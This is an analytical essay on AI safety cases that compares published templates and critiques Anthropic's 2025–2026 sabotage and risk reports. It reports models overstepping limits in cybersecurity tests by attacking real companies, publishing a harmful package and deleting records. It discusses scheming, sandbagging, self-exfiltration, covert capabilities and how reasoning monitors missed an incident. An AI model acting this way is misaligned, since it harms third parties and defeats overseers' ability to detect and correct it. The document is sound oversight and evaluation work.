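The ethics level can reveal problems that the other templates don't cover. One claim at this level is that no group bears the risks without sharing in the benefits. The shop owner saves money by using an agent, while customers bear the risk of having their addresses leaked. The customers may get faster replies, but a neighbour whose name appears in a delivery note bears a similar risk and gets no benefit.

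At the system level, the case relies on York's SACE guidance, with a separate argument to justify confidence in the list of hazardous scenarios. Describing the setting properly requires studying how people actually work. For example, the official procedure in an intensive care unit may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may approve the drug verbally and write the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required the prescription first could delay urgent treatment.

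Habli and colleagues use a wildfire-detection satellite to show how the levels connect. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system has to identify 95% of active fires in its images of the area, locate each one to within 200 metres and report it within three hours of the fire starting. Another hazard is sending firefighters to a fire that doesn't exist, so false alarms must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. Engineers then work out from these requirements what the AI model must achieve, so its pass mark is based on what firefighters need. A general test of image recognition would have no such link to safety.

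The BIG argument addresses composition better than a case about a model alone, because it considers how the model, other software and people work together. It also relies more on the environment assumption, since the developer has to describe the setting in detail. That is feasible for a satellite that does one job, but for an agent that does whatever its users think of, the system level may have to consist mainly of limits on what the agent can reach. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues also point to early templates such as Balesni's, which have unsolved problems of their own.

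### Safety at release and safety through life

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases concentrate on a model's release, and this applies to most of these designs, which often rely on testers finding nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engineering, where test flights matter, but an aircraft is safe mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development.

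Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for each stage, because they think these hide the connections between stages. *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes a "pretraining safety case" for the stage when a model first learns from large amounts of data. Suppose a supplier trains a model to settle complaints quickly, and the shop owner later tells it to keep complaints down. Each decision may look harmless in its own safety case, but together they encourage the agent to refund people who haven't complained.

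Their alternative is one GSN argument covering two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the argument covers development, deployment and post-deployment. It still divides the problem by hazard and stage, so it also needs the listing and composition assumptions. Its advantage is that a single claim covers all the stages, and reviewers can ask whether decisions at one stage undermine those at another.

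The best reply is that supporters of AI safety cases had already recommended updating them throughout a system's life. Buhl, Sett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers should start a safety case during design and training, use it to find missing safeguards, and keep revising it after release. If the case relies on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should measure the actual rate in use, and review the case when someone finds a new way to trick the model. This approach is close to a dynamic safety case.

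Goemans and colleagues also present their template as a possible building block for a full safety case, which they didn't think anyone could write in 2024, so it is unfair to criticise the template for being incomplete. But Feakins and colleagues are right that the published templates cover the testing of finished models in much more detail than earlier decisions. In January 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* added a reusable template for updating and redeploying a system, which fills part of the gap. Such a template is more important for agents than for other models, because users often give agents new tools after release.

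### Who asks for a safety case

Most demands for AI safety cases come from companies' own policies. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues reported in May 2025 that Google DeepMind had committed to writing them for future models whose abilities crossed certain thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to producing similar documents. Anthropic has since begun publishing risk reports.

The law requires less than the templates do. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must manage the risks from those models, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to check compliance. Feakins and colleagues note that advanced AI still lacks the established regulations and standards that set safety requirements in industries such as offshore oil.

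### How the templates compare

All of these designs depend on the listing assumption. Inability arguments require less knowledge of the environment but rely more on good testing and on models not gaining new abilities later. The debate sketch relies less on the model staying the same, because training continues during use, but it needs a setting in which errors do little harm. The BIG argument covers the most interactions and needs the most knowledge of the setting.

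| Design | Listing | Environment | Composition | Independence | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer's framework | High: testers must find dangerous strategies as well as attackers can | Low for inability, high for trustworthiness | High: subsystems come first, then their interactions | Medium: many copies may fail at once | High: new tools or training may add abilities |
| Cyber inability template | High: it lists known attacks and leaves novel ones to monitoring | Low, but test tasks must predict real attacks | Medium: acceptable risks must add up to an acceptable total | Medium: one weakness in testing can affect many results | High: better software may make the model more capable |
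| Balesni's scheming arguments | High: the graph must include every relevant ability | Low for inability, high for evidence about what the model wants | Medium: separate test results must combine correctly | High: sandbagging can defeat several arguments | High: later training may change the model's aims |
| Debate sketch | Medium: a sealed data centre leaves few routes to harm | Medium: the setting must be low-stakes and the judging accurate | High: sub-claims that pass separately must support the whole answer | High: errors must not cluster | Medium: continued training must keep errors rare |
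| BIG argument | High: a separate argument supports the list of hazards | High: the developer must describe how people really work | Medium: it examines the whole system, but in linked modules | Medium: backups and monitors must not share weaknesses | Medium: the developer must keep revising the case |

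## Anthropic's risk reports as a worked case

Safety case templates leave blanks for developers to fill in. Anthropic has tried to fill them in for agents that people already use, in a series of "risk reports" on whether its models might misbehave in ways that lead to catastrophe. It avoids the term "safety case" because, as Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the term might suggest that they had met a risk level fixed in advance, when they were only estimating the risk. They knew of no other leading AI developer that had published a complete argument of this kind. Anthropic still breaks a top claim into sub-claims and offers evidence for each, so the five assumptions apply to its reports as much as to any safety case.

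### From a pilot to a full report

The pilot report came out on 28 October 2025 and covered the situation that summer, when the main model of concern was Claude Opus 4. It assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues judged this risk to be very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They didn't think this was enough, so they also analysed the most likely routes to sabotage one at a time.

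Two teams reviewed the pilot: an internal group that looks for faults in Anthropic's safety work, and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Both saw evidence that the public version leaves out, and they agreed with the rating but doubted some of the arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied its conclusion to future models within a stated scope, which puts explicit limits on the stability assumption.

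In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a *Sabotage Risk Report* for a newer model, Opus 4.6. The report claimed that experience with earlier models and with training gave no reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests had found none, and that the model could not undermine those tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic used much the same argument in its company-wide *Risk Report* of February 2026.

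In April Anthropic rated the risk from its next model, Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. It had seen the model misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had occasionally tried to hide what they were doing. The next full report, in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company did not plan to release Model 2.

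### How the August argument divides the risk

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) starts from single computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. The risk R is the total catastrophic harm to expect from such computations, after subtracting whatever the safeguards prevent. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

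$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The listed part covers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular pieces of it. It could plant flaws in code, or poison training data, to help a later model. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep an unauthorised copy running inside. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. The unlisted part covers every other pathway, and the engineered part covers misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately introduced.

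Anthropic then divides the listed part by type of misalignment. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and *context-dependent* if it would appear in so few situations that tests could miss it. For each of these types, the harm is a product:

$$R_{\text{listed}} = \sum_{i} P_i \times H_i \times F_i$$

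P is the probability that this type of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and F is the fraction of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Eight claims support the estimate.

| Claim | Anthropic's stated confidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models lack strong covert capabilities | Such capabilities are "unlikely" | No single term, but many of the other claims |
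| 2. Known misalignment does little catastrophic harm | Expected harm is "low" | H for known misalignment, whose P is high because Anthropic has seen it |
| 3. Models have no severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed | Such misalignment is "very unlikely" | P for unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 4. Unknown context-dependent misalignment does little harm | Expected harm is "low", with less confidence than in Claim 3 | P × H for this type |
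| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | "Likely" | F for both types |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "Somewhat likely" | F for this type |
| 7. The list of pathways is sufficient | Remaining risk is low | The unlisted part |
| 8. Nobody has engineered dangerous misalignment | Risk is "low" | The engineered part |

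Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to see. The training of the current models probably didn't produce misalignment that would stay hidden until deployment, and tests of those models found none. Anthropic judges that each argument alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". The arguments support the claim separately, but they could fail together because they all assume that misalignment of this kind would have been visible.

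Anthropic supports Claim 4 with weaker versions of the same arguments, since misalignment that appears in few situations is easier to miss. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models probably can't.

For Claim 5, the main argument concerns harm inside the company that people could still reverse. A model would probably have to try several times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic was watching, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then prevent the harm. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of:

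$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

This is consistent with "likely" but wouldn't support a stronger claim. The argument is also less useful for irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, because one success is enough to cause the harm.

Anthropic offers less support for the last two claims. It thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight pathways. For engineered misalignment, it argues that hiding a flaw from the company's checks would be difficult and that few people capable of it would want a catastrophe.

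### A sum that is true by definition

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this decomposition an "accounting identity". A pathway is either on the list or not, and misalignment is either known or unknown, so the parts must add up to the whole. This is an advantage over the cyber inability template, where some divisions are valid only if a list is complete. But a division that is true by definition doesn't show how large the risk is. The difficulty now lies in the unlisted part, which plays the same role as U, the losses from hazards missing from the shop owner's list.

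Mowshowitz thinks the eight pathways are a useful list of things that could go wrong but rejects Claim 7. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic tends to pick the clearest form of a danger, argue that this form is unlikely, and conclude that the danger is unlikely. Mowshowitz would give the list more weight if it were a "held out test set", which is a set of examples kept out of training and used later to check whether a model has learned more than the examples it saw. A developer who designs defences against eight dangers, and then finds that they handle those eight, has learned little about whether they would handle a ninth.

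The shop owner could run a proper test of this kind by finalizing the safeguards first and then asking an outsider for eight ways the agent could lose money. If the safeguards stop all eight, and the eight are a fair sample, the earlier formula for clean trials gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 31% of such dangers would get through. Eight successes would therefore be weak evidence, even though nobody used the list to design the safeguards. The sample wouldn't be entirely fair either, since outsiders too tend to miss the dangers that are hardest to imagine. The test is still worth running, because the owner would learn something new from even one failure.

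Claim 8 causes a simpler problem. No part of the risk can be negative, so the total risk can't be smaller than any one part. Mowshowitz points out that if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the overall risk can't be "very low". Mowshowitz also knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Without one, a reader can't check whether several low risks add up to a low risk or a medium one.

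### One claim beneath the others

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to assess and control it. Claim 1 matters so much because most of the other evidence comes from looking for misbehaviour and not finding it, which is reassuring only if a misbehaving model would probably leave signs. Anthropic accepts in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

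Claim 1 is an inability argument, and its evidence comes from tests in which models were bad at tasks such as disguising their actions or reasoning without writing it down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose. Balesni and colleagues found the same circularity in tests for sandbagging.

This example covers only the term for unknown pervasive misalignment and assumes a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false. The figures below are invented to show how one shared claim can affect two factors at once.

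| | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the misalignment exists | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Fraction of its harm that safeguards fail to prevent | 30% | 90% | 36% |

Someone who estimated the two factors separately would multiply the averages and get 0.019 × 0.36, or about 0.7% of the harm that the misalignment could do. The correct figure is:

$$0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.30 \;+\; 0.1 \times 0.10 \times 0.90 \;\approx\; 0.012$$

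This is 1.7 times as high, and about three quarters of it comes from the unlikely case in which Claim 1 is false. The formula still holds, but F has to be the fraction that gets past the safeguards *when the misalignment exists*. If the misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it, Claim 1 is more likely false than true, and F is about 62%.

Mowshowitz objects to Claim 6 for the same reason. If Anthropic had missed pervasive misalignment in a model, it would badly misunderstand the model, and its safeguards would be unlikely to prevent the harm. Anthropic discusses Claim 6's dependence on Claim 1 and says only that prevention is "somewhat likely". Even that seems generous, because Claim 6 covers the case where detection has already failed.

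The report lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and they might recognise tests more often. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Relevant abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow. The report does not list the possibility that a pathway exists beyond the eight it considers. Sudden changes would threaten the stability assumption, which is already in doubt because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that when it reviews a model before using it internally, most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions.

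Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. A model could be misaligned only when it is sure nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain.

### Agents that interfere by accident

Anthropic includes only misaligned computations in its sum and deliberately leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, even if the results are serious. Mowshowitz reports an objection from Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, that an AI system could carelessly start a group of helper agents that went on to do harm, and that starting them would be an error but not misaligned.

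Most of the ways agents interfere with each other are of this kind. When two copies of the shop agent each refund the same broken lamp, neither has done anything a reasonable person would object to. The sepsis teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied are a harder case, because responsibility was so spread out that it isn't obvious which computation, if any, was misaligned. A sum over computations may leave out harm that comes only from their combination.

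Anthropic does consider some interactions, all of them deliberate. Two of the eight pathways involve one model helping a later one, and Anthropic's staff look for agents that try to hide their own activity or another agent's. Mowshowitz points out that much of the damage in OpenAI's incident, including damage to its training process, was incidental, and still counts that as misalignment in a high-stakes setting. A report can reasonably have a narrow scope, and deliberate sabotage deserves its own argument. But a "low" rating for sabotage does not show how safely a large group of well-meaning agents would run a company's systems, and the composition assumption is hardest to justify for such groups.

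### Models that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026, two weeks after the date the August report applies to, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had started checking old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter published by US Rep. Casar's office.

The checks covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. In August Anthropic found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January, among records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, found nothing else as serious, and published an assessment in September.

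The same outside partner had built all the tests, each a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it reached a security company's database |
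| Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It found no sign of hidden goals, of agents working together, or of attempts to conceal their actions.

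A separate incident occurred in tests where the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

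None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't refute any of the eight claims as Anthropic worded them, but they weaken the evidence for several.

The claims that rely on testing are the most clearly weakened. Anthropic wrote in September that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The original tests had therefore missed a behaviour that was common in the right situation, which is the worry behind Claim 4. The environment assumption failed because the tests left out a kind of situation that the model later met.

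Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time in the reconstruction, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the figure implies for real systems, where the rate could be higher or lower.

The evidence for Claim 1 is mixed. The models did not try to conceal their actions, as one would expect if they lacked covert capabilities or were not inclined to use them. But Anthropic's July account was wrong because it took the models' written reasoning at face value, and Anthropic relies on the same kind of written reasoning to judge what models intend. Its later analysis found weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote sometimes differed from its internal state. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but continued until the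 evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. Its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they too treated the environment as simulated. The same biased reasoning would have defeated both the model's own judgement and the check on it, much as a wrong order record misleads two of the shop's safeguards. The filters on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, which is encouraging. But even if the incidents were independent trials, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the filters miss fewer than 63% of such incidents.

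Claim 5 requires Anthropic to notice at least one attempt in time. The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found them only when it reviewed old records. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should be sure the company would notice the next time. However, the incidents occurred in tests built by a partner, and the main argument for Claim 5 concerns work inside Anthropic, which the company monitors more closely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents and paused some riskier training for several weeks. These changes may make Claim 5 more plausible for later models than for those in the risk report.

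### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report, and gave the recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. It also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, and that it had chosen the higher one because it was less certain. (The wording had already shifted in June, when Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Mythos 5 that alignment risk "remains" low.)

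The incidents did not fit any of the eight pathways, so they did not raise any listed term in the sum. Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less confident in the argument as a whole. That is sensible, because a surprise of one kind makes surprises of other kinds more likely. But the final rating therefore depends on a judgement about how far to trust the eight claims, and the decomposition gives no way to calculate that.

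Mowshowitz thinks "very low" would have been misleading and leans towards "medium". He still considers a catastrophe in the near term unlikely, but reading the report made him slightly less confident of this, because he had expected stronger arguments. He was nevertheless grateful that Anthropic had disclosed many alarming things it could have kept to itself.

Outsiders have had uneven chances to check the argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so. Anthropic published a review by its own model, Claude, which raised the same concern as Mowshowitz, that training might have fitted the models to the tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but a model is a poor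 independent check on an assessment of closely related models.

METR also reviewed the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. A review based only on the report can find gaps in its reasoning but can't verify Anthropic's description of the evidence.

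METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the section on AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk is automation doubling the pace of progress, and Anthropic had concluded that its models were below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

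Anthropic had reworded that threshold in the same report, along with one for new biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but the shop owner could also find good reasons to lower the reviewer's pass mark after a bad month. Mowshowitz wants developers to honour their thresholds even when they think crossing one would be harmless, and to need much stronger reasons to change a threshold that a model is about to cross.
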